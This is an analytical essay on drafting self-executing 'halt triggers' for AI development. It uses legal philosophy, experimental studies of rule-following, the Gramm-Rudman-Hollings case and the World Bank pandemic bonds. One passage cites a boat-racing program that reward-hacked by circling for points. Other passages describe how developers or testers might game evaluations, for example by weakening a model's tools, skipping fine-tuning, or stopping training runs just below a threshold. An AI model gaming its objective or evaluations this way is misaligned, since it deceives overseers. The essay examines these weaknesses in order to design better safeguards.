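The tools did worse. The dictionary definition was so broad that most judges who relied on it classed a baby carrier worn on the shoulder as a vehicle. More than a third of the judges who relied on the usage data, which was too narrow, said that buses, trucks and ambulances were not vehicles, though the judges who were asked directly unanimously said they were. Tobia estimates that someone relying on either tool alone would misjudge the ordinary meaning between 20% and 35% of the time. On the hardest items, 80% to 100% of users misjudged it.

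The stroller results support the blog reader, since judges using the definition answered differently from judges using their own sense of the word. The bicycle results support Tamanaha, because most people call a bicycle a vehicle when nobody has mentioned a park. Hart's doubt about bicycles therefore probably came from the rule and not from the word.

Usage data can also miss things that a word covers. Supporters of the method reported on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that their databases contained rare examples of "vehicle" meaning a bicycle and none of it meaning an aeroplane. Yet most people in each of Tobia's groups said an aeroplane is a vehicle. People can recognise that a word covers something without ever having used it that way, so a new kind of AI model could fall under a trigger's words even if nobody had described such a model in those terms.

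Tobia asked about a noun, while Fuller's main complaint was about rules. Tobia himself points out that a ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might not. The rest of the sentence can change which things count as core cases, but a car is one under either wording.

### Whether people follow the words or the purpose

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested what people do when a rule's words and purpose conflict. In the first of four studies, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs after one ran about and barked. The owner's stated aim was to spare customers a nuisance. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases and rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly the animal or object was a dog and how clearly it bothered customers. Six of the cases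 came out as follows:

| What the customer brought | Said the customer broke the rule | "Was a dog" | "Bothered customers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dead dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Volunteers mostly followed the rule's wording. They were almost as likely to say the quiet dog broke the rule as the badly behaved one, and they usually said the robot didn't, though they found it nearly as annoying as a badly behaved dog. The guide dog was an exception. Volunteers rated it just as much a dog as the quiet dog and no more of a nuisance, but only about half as many thought it broke the rule. Presumably they were thinking of the blind customer's needs, which neither the rule nor its stated aim mentions.

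The second study gave 200 volunteers four rules, including Hart's about vehicles and Fuller's about sleeping. Another rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks that rule's wording but leaves the floor clean, while a visitor with muddy bare feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. Across the four rules, volunteers saw a violation in 62% of cases that broke only the wording and in 22% of cases that defeated only the purpose. About half the volunteers had legal training, and they showed the same pattern.

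The other two studies make this preference for wording look less firm. In the third, 175 volunteers judged borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates text messages under a law against texting at the wheel. Some judged whether the driver had broken the law, and others whether he had sent a text message or deserved blame. Across 24 cases, judgments that someone had broken a rule matched judgments of blame about as closely as they matched the wording.

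The fourth study, with 364 people, used clear cases again but varied the questions. When Struchiner and colleagues did not ask about blame, people rated the two kinds of case almost equally as violations, at about 3.5 on a seven-point scale. When they also asked whether the person deserved blame, the average rose to 4.6 for cases like the new shoes but stayed at about 3.5 for cases like the muddy feet. The researchers think that people who have already given their moral opinion treat the question about the rule as separate. If they are right, people following a halt procedure would answer "Does the model meet the condition?" more literally if they were also asked "Is the model dangerous?" as a separate question.

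Most of the participants were Brazilians recruited through social media, and many of the rules were household or restaurant rules. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen 2022) extended the work to fifteen countries, with 5,794 participants across all the studies. People again relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, though how much more varied markedly between countries. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople because they gave less weight to their own moral view of the act. In a two-player game, people kept closer to the literal meaning when they earned a reward for matching a partner they could not communicate with.

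These findings count against the claim that applying a rule always requires consulting its purpose. They also show that people don't reliably ignore purpose, even when the words are clear, so a drafter who wants a rule applied literally has to ask for that.

### Two test cases for the specimen trigger

Suppose the drafters of the specimen trigger wanted to prevent AI from speeding up AI development so much that nobody could check the results. Fuller's examples then have close counterparts.

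A university trains a model on computers with no outside connection to study how such models behave. Months of testing show that it can do everything a skilled AI researcher does. It works no faster than one person and costs more than a researcher's salary, and the university will delete its weights in the summer. The remaining training would only teach it to write its reports in French. The trigger's wording plainly requires a halt, but an isolated model that does the work of one researcher does nothing that the drafters feared.

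A company trains a model that only writes low-level code for AI chips. The model cannot propose an experiment or interpret a result, so nobody would say that it does a researcher's work. But its code makes training ten times cheaper, and the company uses the savings to produce a stronger general model every few weeks. The trigger plainly does not apply, although its drafters wanted to stop this kind of acceleration.

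Nobody has yet run the experiment with AI rules, but if people apply halt triggers the way they apply rules about shoes and dogs, most will say that the university has broken the rule and the company has not. They might disagree about the university's model if it were also close to finding a cure for a disease, as they did about the guide dog.

The university's model is also harder to judge harmless than the memorial truck. Anyone can see that a truck on a pedestal will not run people over, but judging a model requires tests, which may miss some of its abilities, and assumptions about who might copy it and what they would do with it. A drafter who added an exception for harmless models would therefore bring back the judgement about risk that the trigger was supposed to replace.

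Cases this clear may be uncommon. *Standard Textualism*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, examined every divided decision on the meaning of a statute in the US Supreme Court's 2020, 2021 and 2022 terms. Few involved a conflict between a precise text and its purpose. The justices mostly disagreed about broad wording that left a lot for a court to fill in. "The work of a skilled AI researcher" is similarly broad and may cause more disputes over borderline cases than over clear ones.

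### What a ban on exceptions gains and loses

On Schauer's view, a drafter can add a sentence forbidding anyone to excuse a model that meets the condition. This would take away the developer's most promising argument. The company with the most to lose from a halt also knows more about its model than any outsider, so its assurance that the model is harmless deserves little trust, even if true.

A ban on exceptions also helps rivals who disagree about danger, because they may still agree on what the words cover. The players in Hannikainen's game similarly used literal meaning to match partners they could not talk to. Struchiner and colleagues also report Schauer's argument that officials who stick to the text may make fewer mistakes overall than officials who look for the best result in each case, because consequences are hard to judge. The consequences of training a new model are very hard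 to judge, but the argument works only if the trigger's wording identifies dangerous models fairly well. The company's chip-code model is an example of how the wording can fail to do so.

Under the ban, the university must abandon a harmless project, and the world loses whatever people would have learned from it about controlling such models.

Strict adherence to the words also protects the company with the chip-code model. The drafter could avoid this by forbidding exceptions in one direction only. Nobody could excuse a model that met the condition, but a regulator could order a halt to other models that it found dangerous. To give developers fair warning, the rule could penalise them over those other models only after they disobeyed an order. This additional power would depend entirely on the regulator's judgement, but the main trigger would still leave no choice about clear cases.

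People can also override a ban on exceptions. The statute in *Riggs* listed the circumstances that would defeat a will, and killing the person who made it was not among them, but the court added it. Judges may instead apply a statute as written, as they did in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, but Congress amended the Endangered Species Act later that year. A company that writes its own halt trigger can amend it faster than Congress can amend a statute. The ban therefore leaves the power to make exceptions with whoever can change the rule. It is most useful when changing the rule is slow and public and needs the agreement of people who gain nothing from letting the model continue.

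Even if everyone respects a ban on exceptions, it only determines what must happen to a model that the rule's words cover. Some models will be borderline, like Tobia's canoe, which divided judges as evenly as it divided everyone else, and the ban does not help anyone decide whether the words cover them.

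## Applying a rule and interpreting it

Some philosophers and lawyers hold, mainly because of a regress argument, that no text settles its own application, even to a case that seems clear. If they are right, drafters cannot write a self-executing halt trigger, because someone will have to choose what the words mean each time.

### The regress

Suppose a company's staff must decide whether a model meets the specimen trigger. People can read the trigger in more than one way, so the staff first write a guidance note explaining "the work of a skilled AI researcher". But people can read the note in more than one way too. The staff then need a second note to explain the first and a third to explain the second, and they never reach a text they can apply without interpreting it first.

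Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He called the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule the "power of judgement". As *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* explains, he held that rules do not guide this ability, because people would then need further rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. He considered judgement a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor may know much medical theory and still fail to recognise a disease in a patient. *Theory and practice* (2001) quotes a 1793 essay in which Kant wrote that a general rule needs "an act of judgement" to pick out the cases it covers.

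Kant's argument shows that rules cannot replace the people who apply them, but it does not show that those people have a choice about what the rules mean. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance uses judgement in Kant's sense without choosing between two meanings of "measles". The drafter of a halt trigger can accept that someone has to understand the text, provided they don't also have to choose its meaning.

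Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) seems to threaten even this. Section 85 compares a rule to a signpost. A walker could take the pointing finger to mean the opposite direction, and more signposts would not help, because the walker could misread those too. In section 185, a teacher trains a pupil to write a series of numbers by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. He has taken the instruction to mean "add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000, six up to 3,000 and so on". Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both rules. Sebok's *Finding Wittgenstein at the Core of the Rule of Recognition* (1999) notes that any such series fits infinitely many formulas.

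The teacher can explain the instruction again, but the pupil may understand the explanation in his own odd way. In section 198 Wittgenstein concludes that an interpretation cannot support a rule, because the interpretation needs support as much as the rule does. Section 201 states the resulting paradox that no rule could determine what anyone should do, because people could interpret it to fit any action.

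The American philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this paradox in a 1982 book. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke argued that no fact about the person's past behaviour or thoughts proves the sceptic wrong, and that all that remains is a community that accepts some answers and corrects others. According to Sebok, many legal scholars have followed Kripke.

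Kripke's argument is of little use to a drafter, because it applies to addition as much as to "skilled AI researcher". It would make a limit of 10^26 operations just as uncertain as a ban on models that are "too dangerous", so it gives no reason to prefer one wording to another. Sebok also cites the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter, who argue that judges can keep following rules as they do now even if Kripke is right.

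### Following a rule without interpreting it

Later in section 201, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. People can always add one interpretation to another, and he takes this to show that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation. People display this grasp when they obey or break the rule in actual cases. He proposes reserving the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

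If people had to interpret every rule before applying it, they could never apply one, because each interpretation would need interpreting first. Yet people apply rules all the time. Even when words could be taken in several ways, someone need not choose one of those ways before acting. A walker, for example, normally follows a signpost without first deciding how to interpret it.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker developed the reply in a 1985 commentary on Wittgenstein. The regress depends on treating a rule and the acts that comply with it as separate things that an interpretation has to connect. Baker and Hacker hold that they are internally related, meaning that nobody can understand the rule without knowing what complies with it. A pupil who does not see that 1,002 comes after 1,000 has not yet understood "add two", so no interpretation is needed to connect the rule to that step.

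Andrei Marmor applied the same idea to law in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (1992). He argued that a rule is a sign whose meaning cannot be fixed by another sign, and that people show they understand it by how they use it. On this view, asking why a car counts as a vehicle is like asking why people call a red patch red. Hart seems to have agreed. He warned that canons of interpretation are themselves general rules that need interpretation, but Sebok points out that Hart used the word "interpretation" only for the penumbra and thought people recognised plain cases without it. Fuller's case for purpose depends on the opposite assumption, that every application involves an interpretation.

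None of this requires a rule's drafters to have imagined every case it covers. In section 195, which McDowell (1984) quotes, Wittgenstein considers the feeling that someone who grasps a meaning already has its whole future use in mind. He accepts that the use is present "in some sense" and objects only to the idea that this is strange. The teacher who said "add two" meant the pupil to write 1,002 after 1,000, whether or not the teacher had thought of that number.

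Scholars disagree about how to read section 201. Johannessen, in *The Paradox in PU § 201*, reads Wittgenstein as opposing the idea that understanding always involves interpretation, and reports that most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke for forgetting the second part of the passage. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that the passage undermines itself and does not oppose any definite theory. But the reply to the regress is good whether or not Wittgenstein meant it as a theory.

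The reply does not make every case clear. Wittgenstein wrote in section 87 that a signpost is in order if it fulfils its purpose under normal circumstances. An explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, but not every one that somebody could imagine. Someone may therefore understand the word "vehicle" completely and still not know whether a canoe is one. The drafter still has to work with Hart's core and penumbra, and it is unclear how large the core is for a phrase that people have only just begun to use about machines.

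### Whether AI terms have a shared practice

The walker can follow a signpost without interpreting it because, as Wittgenstein writes in section 198, there is an established custom of using signposts. Other people have taught the walker how to use them and would correct a mistake. Wittgenstein adds in section 242 that people who share a language must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. If two people define "red" identically but never agree about which things are red, they do not mean the same thing by the word.

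Supervisors, hiring committees and reviewers constantly judge whether a human being is a skilled AI researcher. They have rarely needed to decide which abilities make someone skilled, because a person's abilities tend to come together. Someone who can design a good experiment can usually also explain it, notice when a result looks wrong and remember what happened last week. A model may have some of these abilities and lack others, so people who agreed about every human candidate may disagree about the model.

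Measurement also depends on the thing measured staying fairly stable. In section 142 Wittgenstein observes that it would be pointless to price cheese by weight if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. A model's measured ability changes with the test setup, so two testers who mean the same thing by "can do the work" may reach opposite conclusions about the same weights. They need to agree on a setup before their judgements can match.

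Specialists can develop a practice that the public lacks. In *Synar v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the calculation standards in a federal budget law partly for this reason. The court wrote that the standards might seem vague to laymen but would be more precise to officials who were used to making such calculations and had years of experience under an earlier budget act.

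Model testers could build up similar experience. To check whether they have, a drafter could give several teams the same descriptions of models and compare their answers, much as Tobia did with vehicles. If nearly all the teams agree on whether the trigger applies to a model, its words probably have a settled meaning for models of that kind, though the next model might be unlike any in the exercise.

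Many of the specialists work for the companies a trigger would stop, so they have a motive to read "can do the work" leniently. If testers gradually became more lenient together, their agreement would hide the change. Baker and Hacker could say the testers were no longer following the original rule, but on Kripke's account critics could appeal to little except the agreement of a wider community. Either way, critics would need a public record of earlier decisions to show that the reading had shifted.

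### Fact-finding, application and interpretation

Disputes over a halt trigger are easier to resolve if people separate what a model does from what the trigger's words require. Suppose a developer tests a model on forty research projects that the developer's staff have already completed. Testers must establish how many projects the model finishes, whether it copied published answers and whether it would succeed again on a second attempt. None of this fact-finding depends on what the trigger means, but it can still take a lot of judgement. The word "can" in the trigger covers more than the forty projects, so the testers also have to predict how the model would do on other projects and with better tools. Honest experts may agree on what the trigger means and still make different predictions.

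The trigger may then be easy to apply. The model might finish all forty projects and then run the laboratory's research for a year, choosing the problems and directing the experiments, with results that outside specialists rate above those of the staff. Anyone who understands the trigger will recognise, without choosing between readings of it, that this model can do the work of a skilled AI researcher and that a program that only sorts photographs cannot.

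Suppose that the model finishes only two of the forty projects as it stands, but finishes all of them after testers fine-tune it for a week on the laboratory's records. Everyone accepts both results, but they disagree about whether "can" describes what the model does now or what it could do after a week of fine-tuning. The text allows both readings, and more testing will not decide between them. Someone has to choose, and this is interpretation in the strict sense. If others treat the choice as binding, it will also apply to the next model that improves with fine-tuning.

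Interpretation also affects which facts testers look for. If "can" includes what a model could do after fine-tuning, testers must fine-tune it before they report a result. A company that prefers the narrower reading may skip this step and announce that its tests found the model below the threshold. That conclusion depends on how the company chose to read "can", although it sounds like a finding of fact. Requiring companies to publish their reading with the result would expose the choice.

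A self-executing trigger cannot leave room for interpretation, but someone still has to establish the facts. If establishing them takes much judgement, that person may effectively decide whether a halt happens. An American budget law from the 1980s had this feature, and a dispute over it reached the Supreme Court.

### An automatic budget cut

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually known as the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991. The maximum fell to zero in the last year. Congress wanted spending cuts to follow automatically if a forecast exceeded the maximum by more than a specified sum. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes how this worked:

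1. The directors of two budget offices, one serving the President and one serving Congress, each forecast the deficit.
2. If it was too high, they calculated the necessary cuts to each programme, taking half from defence, and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO).
3. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures and sent his own report to the President.
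4. The President had to order exactly the cuts in the Comptroller General's report.
5. The cuts took effect unless Congress reduced spending by other means first.

No official in this procedure could decide that the cuts were a bad idea, but the Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, still had plenty to decide, including questions of fact. In his first report, GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986), he explained that the two budget offices had produced different estimates for some defence accounts. Both had been reasonably accurate in the past, so he saw no basis for preferring either method and used the average.

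The main condition was easy to apply. The forecast deficit was $220.5 billion, and the maximum was $171.9 billion. Any deficit above $191.9 billion required the largest cut allowed that year, $11.7 billion. Bowsher concluded that no economic assumptions he might adopt would bring the deficit below that level, so he did not make his own economic forecast. If the forecast deficit had been close to $191.9 billion, the choice of assumptions could have changed the size of the cut.

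Bowsher also had to interpret the law. The budget offices had excluded about $6.3 billion of uncommitted defence money that the Secretary of Defense had authority to move between accounts. Bowsher found no legal basis for exempting it, which added $309 million to the defence cuts. The two offices disagreed about whether the Act covered a federal payment towards interest on the Washington transit authority's bonds, and he decided it did not. His changes were too small to alter the overall cuts of 4.9% for defence programmes and 4.3% for others.

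### Whether the calculation was mechanical

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. Eleven other members of Congress joined him, and a union of Treasury employees brought a similar case. The US Constitution does not let Congress control an official who executes the law, but Congress could start the process of removing the Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The Act's defenders argued that Bowsher was not executing the law in any meaningful sense, because his duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical".

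The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence and struck down the automatic procedure by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, held that the Comptroller General had to exercise judgement about facts that affected how the Act applied, and had to interpret the Act to determine which calculations it required. Burger added that the Comptroller General had the final say over the cuts, since the President could not change his figures. Under the Act's fallback procedure, Congress itself then had to vote on the cuts.

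Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result for a different reason. He doubted that anyone could draw a definite line between executive and legislative power. In his view, the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress and was making national policy, which Congress can do only by passing a law. He insisted even more firmly than Burger that the work was not mechanical, because it required "sophisticated economic judgment" about unemployment, interest rates and the future of the economy. Stevens wrote that the Comptroller General was not merely a clerk in a "green eyeshade", and that it would be naive to entrust the nation's economy to "a mindless bank of computers". He noted that the Act itself allowed the Comptroller General's report to differ from the budget offices' report.

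Justice Byron White dissented, but he accepted that the Comptroller General interpreted the Act and carried it out. He thought Congress had written precise criteria to leave the official as little policy choice as possible. White would have upheld the procedure because he saw no realistic danger that Congress would use its removal power to control the official. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, wrote mainly about the remedy. If the two laws were incompatible, he would have blocked the removal power, which Congress had never used, and kept the automatic cuts.

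The lower court's opinion is less consistent on this point. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a complaint that the Act gave officials too much discretion, writing that they had discretion only in finding and predicting facts. It accepted that officials faithfully following the Act might reach different results. Later in the opinion, it held that the Comptroller General also had to interpret provisions that were "not in all respects clear". That passage is closer to what Bowsher did with the defence money and the transit bonds.

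*Bowsher* does not support the claim that people must interpret every rule before they can apply it. Burger used "interpreting" broadly, for working out what a statute requires, and the justices did not suggest that its plain provisions left officials a choice of meanings. The Court decided who could not be in charge of calculating the spending cuts, and it did not hold that Congress could never make cuts automatic. Although the law left no choice about whether to cut, it gave considerable power to the person who produced the figures.

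Drafters can make that person's findings final. The Act barred courts from reviewing the economic data, assumptions and methods the Comptroller General used to calculate total revenue and spending. A halt trigger could protect its testers' findings in the same way, so that a developer could not delay a halt by disputing them in court. But this would make the testers' mistakes harder to correct, and they would have less guidance than Bowsher, who could rely on statutory definitions and years of official practice.

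Who appointed the testers and who could dismiss them would therefore matter a great deal. White argued that because Congress wanted to keep policy choices out of the cuts, it made sense to give the calculation to as nonpartisan and independent an official as possible. The same reasoning favours outside testers for a halt trigger. A developer that could dismiss its own testers would have more power over them than Congress had over Bowsher, since Congress could remove him only for a specified reason and normally needed the President's signature.

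## Rules and standards, and what each costs

Congress settled some questions under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in advance and left the rest to the Comptroller General. Anyone who drafts a law has to divide such decisions between the people who write it and the people who apply it. Legal theorists discuss this division as the choice between rules and standards.

### When the content is fixed

The American legal economist Louis Kaplow gave a widely used definition in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law is a rule to the extent that lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard to the extent that a judge or official does so afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a law against driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides after the journey what speed was excessive on that road in that weather.

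Rules and standards differ in degree, and the difference can change over time. If a court finds that 50 miles an hour was excessive on a wet mountain road, and later courts follow the decision, the standard becomes more like a rule for such roads. The specimen trigger begins closer to a standard than its wording suggests, because whoever assesses the first few models will have to decide much of what "the work of a skilled AI researcher" means.

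Open texture raises the separate question of whether any wording can decide a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a commuter flies to work in a one-person drone, a metre above the road, at 70 miles an hour. A limit of 55 does not settle whether she is driving a vehicle, and neither does a law against "driving a vehicle at an excessive speed". Open texture therefore affects both rules and standards, but it disrupts a rule more. A court applying the standard already has to judge circumstances such as the weather, so it can also judge whether the drone is a vehicle. A traffic officer enforcing the rule with a speed camera expects only to read a number, and may have no authority to decide what a vehicle is.

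### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why rules fit their purposes imperfectly even when their words are clear. A rule-maker who wants to prevent something, such as dangerous driving, bases the rule on an observable fact that usually goes with it, such as a speed above 55 mph. The speed limit is over-inclusive because some people drive safely at 65, and under-inclusive because others drive dangerously at 40.

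The driver at 65 might ask for an exception because she was driving safely. Schauer answers that a rule makes a difference only if people follow it even when its purpose would favor a different result. If officials checked every driver's safety before applying the limit, they would be enforcing "drive safely", and the number would be only a rough guide. Over- and under-inclusion therefore come with having any rule, and Schauer thinks a rule is often worth having despite them.

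How well a rule fits depends on its purpose. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with Hart's park. If the town bans vehicles only to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive, because many vehicles produce none. If the town wants to stop loud music, the ban is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. The specimen trigger is over-inclusive because it covers the university's isolated model, and under-inclusive because it misses the company's chip-code model.

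Kaplow pointed out that much of the difference between a crude rule and a subtle standard comes from the rule's simplicity, though critics of rules often blame it on the rule being fixed beforehand. A long rule with many conditions can fit its purpose about as closely as a standard. The drafters of the specimen trigger could exempt a model that has no outside connection, runs on fewer than a stated number of chips and will be deleted by a stated date. That would spare the university without asking anyone to judge whether its model is harmless. But the exemption would take more work to write, and it would help only with mismatches the drafters had thought of.

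### Predictability and discretion

Duncan Kennedy, a founder of the critical legal studies movement, examined the usual arguments for rules and for standards in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976). One of his examples is the minimum age for making binding contracts, which is meant to protect people too immature to choose for themselves. An age limit of 21 shuts out some mature people and lets in some immature ones, but anyone can check a birth date. If officials judged each person's maturity instead, they could favour people they liked, and nobody could be sure beforehand which contracts would hold.

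A clear rule also helps people who want to do as much harm as the law allows, since they can see exactly where to stop. A developer could end each training run just below a halt trigger and then combine the resulting models into a system that does what the trigger was meant to prevent. A standard such as "good faith" discourages this because the developer cannot know how far it may go. Kennedy thought that arguments about certainty and fairness come in opposing pairs, which rarely settle whether a rule or a standard is better. He thought people's preferences between the two reflect deeper disagreements about how much they owe each other.

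*Problems with Rules* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, sets out the arguments on both sides. Rules save officials from reconsidering everything in each case and keep them from being swayed by irrelevant matters, such as whether they admire the company involved. Rules can also embolden officials to resist pressure to make exceptions, pressure that anyone deciding on a halt would face.

But Sunstein also warned that a strict rule may lead people to use discretion covertly. Police officers ignore drivers who exceed the limit slightly, and juries acquit people whom they think a law treats too harshly. Testers who dread ordering a halt might likewise give a model poorer tools, or less time on each task, and report truthfully that it failed them. Few outsiders would notice the choice of tools, whereas under a standard the testers could argue openly that the model was safe, and outsiders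 could respond.

Sunstein therefore recommended comparing, for each kind of decision, what it costs to decide and what the mistakes cost.

### Counting uses

Kaplow begins by comparing what rules and standards cost the lawmakers who work out what to require, the people who have to find out what is required of them, and the officials who apply the law. A rule is expensive to write because its drafters have to investigate cases beforehand, including many that never arise, but it is then cheap to follow and apply. Writing a standard costs less, but following or applying it takes lawyers, experts and argument each time.

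Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 10*n*. These totals are equal when 90 = 9*n*, so the two break even at 10 uses.

| Models assessed | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 40 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 50 | 150 | 510 |

Even if a halt trigger leads to only a few halts in its lifetime, it may be used often, because every assessment of a model counts as a use, whether or not the answer is "stop". Similarly, drivers use a speed limit whenever they glance at the speedometer, though most never get a ticket. Developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during a single training run, and they might have to assess each one. A trigger that halts one model in ten years could easily have a thousand uses, so the rarity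 of halts is a poor reason to place it in the first row and choose a standard.

The pace of AI development is a better reason to choose a standard. If models outgrow the rule's tests every year, its drafters must pay about the original 100 again each year, and the rule saves money only if developers assess more than 10 models before each rewriting. A standard also lets drafters put off the research until there is a model to examine, when they will know more. That can save a lot of money if they don't yet know what the dangerous models will look like.

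### Counting mistakes

The figures change if wrong answers also have a cost, say 100 each on average. The rule gives a wrong answer for 10% of models and the standard for 4%, because an expert can consider facts that the rule leaves out. Mistakes then add 10 to each use of the rule and 4 to each use of the standard, which brings the cost per use to 11 and 14. The rule still becomes cheaper overall, but only after 30 uses. If a wrong answer costs 200, each use costs 21 under the rule and 18 under the standard, so the rule never becomes cheaper.

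These figures assume that the experts make fewer mistakes than the rule does. Suppose instead that pressure from a developer raises the experts' error rate to 12%, and a wrong answer still costs 100. Each use of the standard then costs 22, twice as much as a use of the rule, and the rule is cheaper in total from the ninth model on. Much of the dispute over halt triggers depends on how these error rates compare, and nobody has good figures for that.

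An average also hides the difference between halting a model needlessly and missing a dangerous one. Suppose a needless halt causes 50 units of harm and a missed dangerous model causes 10,000. A strict rule that needlessly stops 20 models out of 100 and misses none causes 1,000 units of harm. A panel that needlessly stops two and misses one causes 10,100, although it makes only three mistakes. Someone who believes that a needless halt would let a hostile country take the lead in AI would put its harm far above 50, and the strict rule could then cause more harm than the panel.

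### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to insure the world's poorest countries against epidemics. Investors received interest of up to about 11 percentage points above a standard market rate. In return they agreed to lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met the conditions in the prospectus. The Bank wanted the money to arrive early, because international aid had come months too late for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014.

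For a coronavirus, the main conditions were these:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries that the scheme counted, with larger payments at higher totals.
- At least 20 people had died in each of two or more of those countries.
- The number of cases was still growing, according to a statistical formula.

The World Health Organization learned of the first Covid-19 cases on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The twelve weeks ended in late March. The growth condition was the last to be met. On 17 April, AIR Worldwide, the firm that did the calculations, confirmed that the outbreak had met all the conditions as of 31 March. Laboratories had confirmed more than two million cases by 17 April. The scheme then paid out about $196 million.

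Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had predicted the problem a year earlier in *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola* (*Nature*, 2019). Money does the most good while an outbreak is small, but the bonds would pay only after the outbreak had grown large and crossed a border. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, and the bonds paid nothing because no second country had 20 deaths. In 2020, the World Bank dropped its plans for another bond issue.

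The scheme worked well as a self-executing rule. No official could refuse or hurry the payment, and the conditions left little to interpret. It failed because deaths, borders and waiting times were poor proxies for when a poor country needs help.

The drafters chose death counts and dates because investors could put a price on a risk defined that way. Few investors would have bought a bond that paid out whenever the World Bank considered an epidemic serious, since the Bank wanted the money for its members. A halt trigger that rival companies or countries negotiate could go wrong in the same way, because the conditions every party will accept may be the ones that take effect too late. The World Bank's scheme also had a smaller cash fund, which officials could release on expert advice, and that fund did pay for work against Ebola in the Congo.

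### Governance misspecification

*The governance misspecification problem* calls failures of this kind "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or measurements. The article borrows the idea from AI research, where developers often reward a system for something easy to measure instead of what they want. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points rather than for its place in the race. The boat went in circles to collect bonuses, crashed into other boats, occasionally caught fire and never finished the race.

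Two of the article's legal examples resemble possible failures of a halt trigger. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle. On the article's reading, an object that has not completed a circle is not in orbit, so the missiles complied with the treaty while giving the Soviet Union much of what the treaty was supposed to deny it. In 1979, the Soviet Union accepted a ban that expressly named such missiles.

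The other example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties to the music industry. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape, and it defined a "digital musical recording" to exclude anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives, and lost. The appeals court accepted that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but thought the wording was plain. Nobody had to look for a loophole in 1992, because music copying later moved to hard drives, which the definition already excluded.

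Precise wording made both failures worse. If a court had been asked whether the Rio was "a device for copying music digitally", it could have said yes. The article also describes failures in the other direction, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Read literally, its ban on "unauthorized" computer access makes criminals of people who share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Prosecutors brought some cases on such readings before courts narrowed the terms.

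A critic has to know what a rule was for before calling it misspecified, and the article accepts that nobody may be able to state a rule's purpose completely. The pandemic bonds had at least two purposes, to help poor countries quickly and to offer investors a risk they could price. The second purpose partly explains the conditions that kept the bonds from achieving the first. A halt trigger meant both to prevent disasters and to reassure competitors could face the same conflict.

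### Waiting periods and the power to block

The 2026 proposals for slowing AI divide partly into rules and standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better ones) and pacing the frontier. Amodei fears a point at which models build their successors without human understanding.

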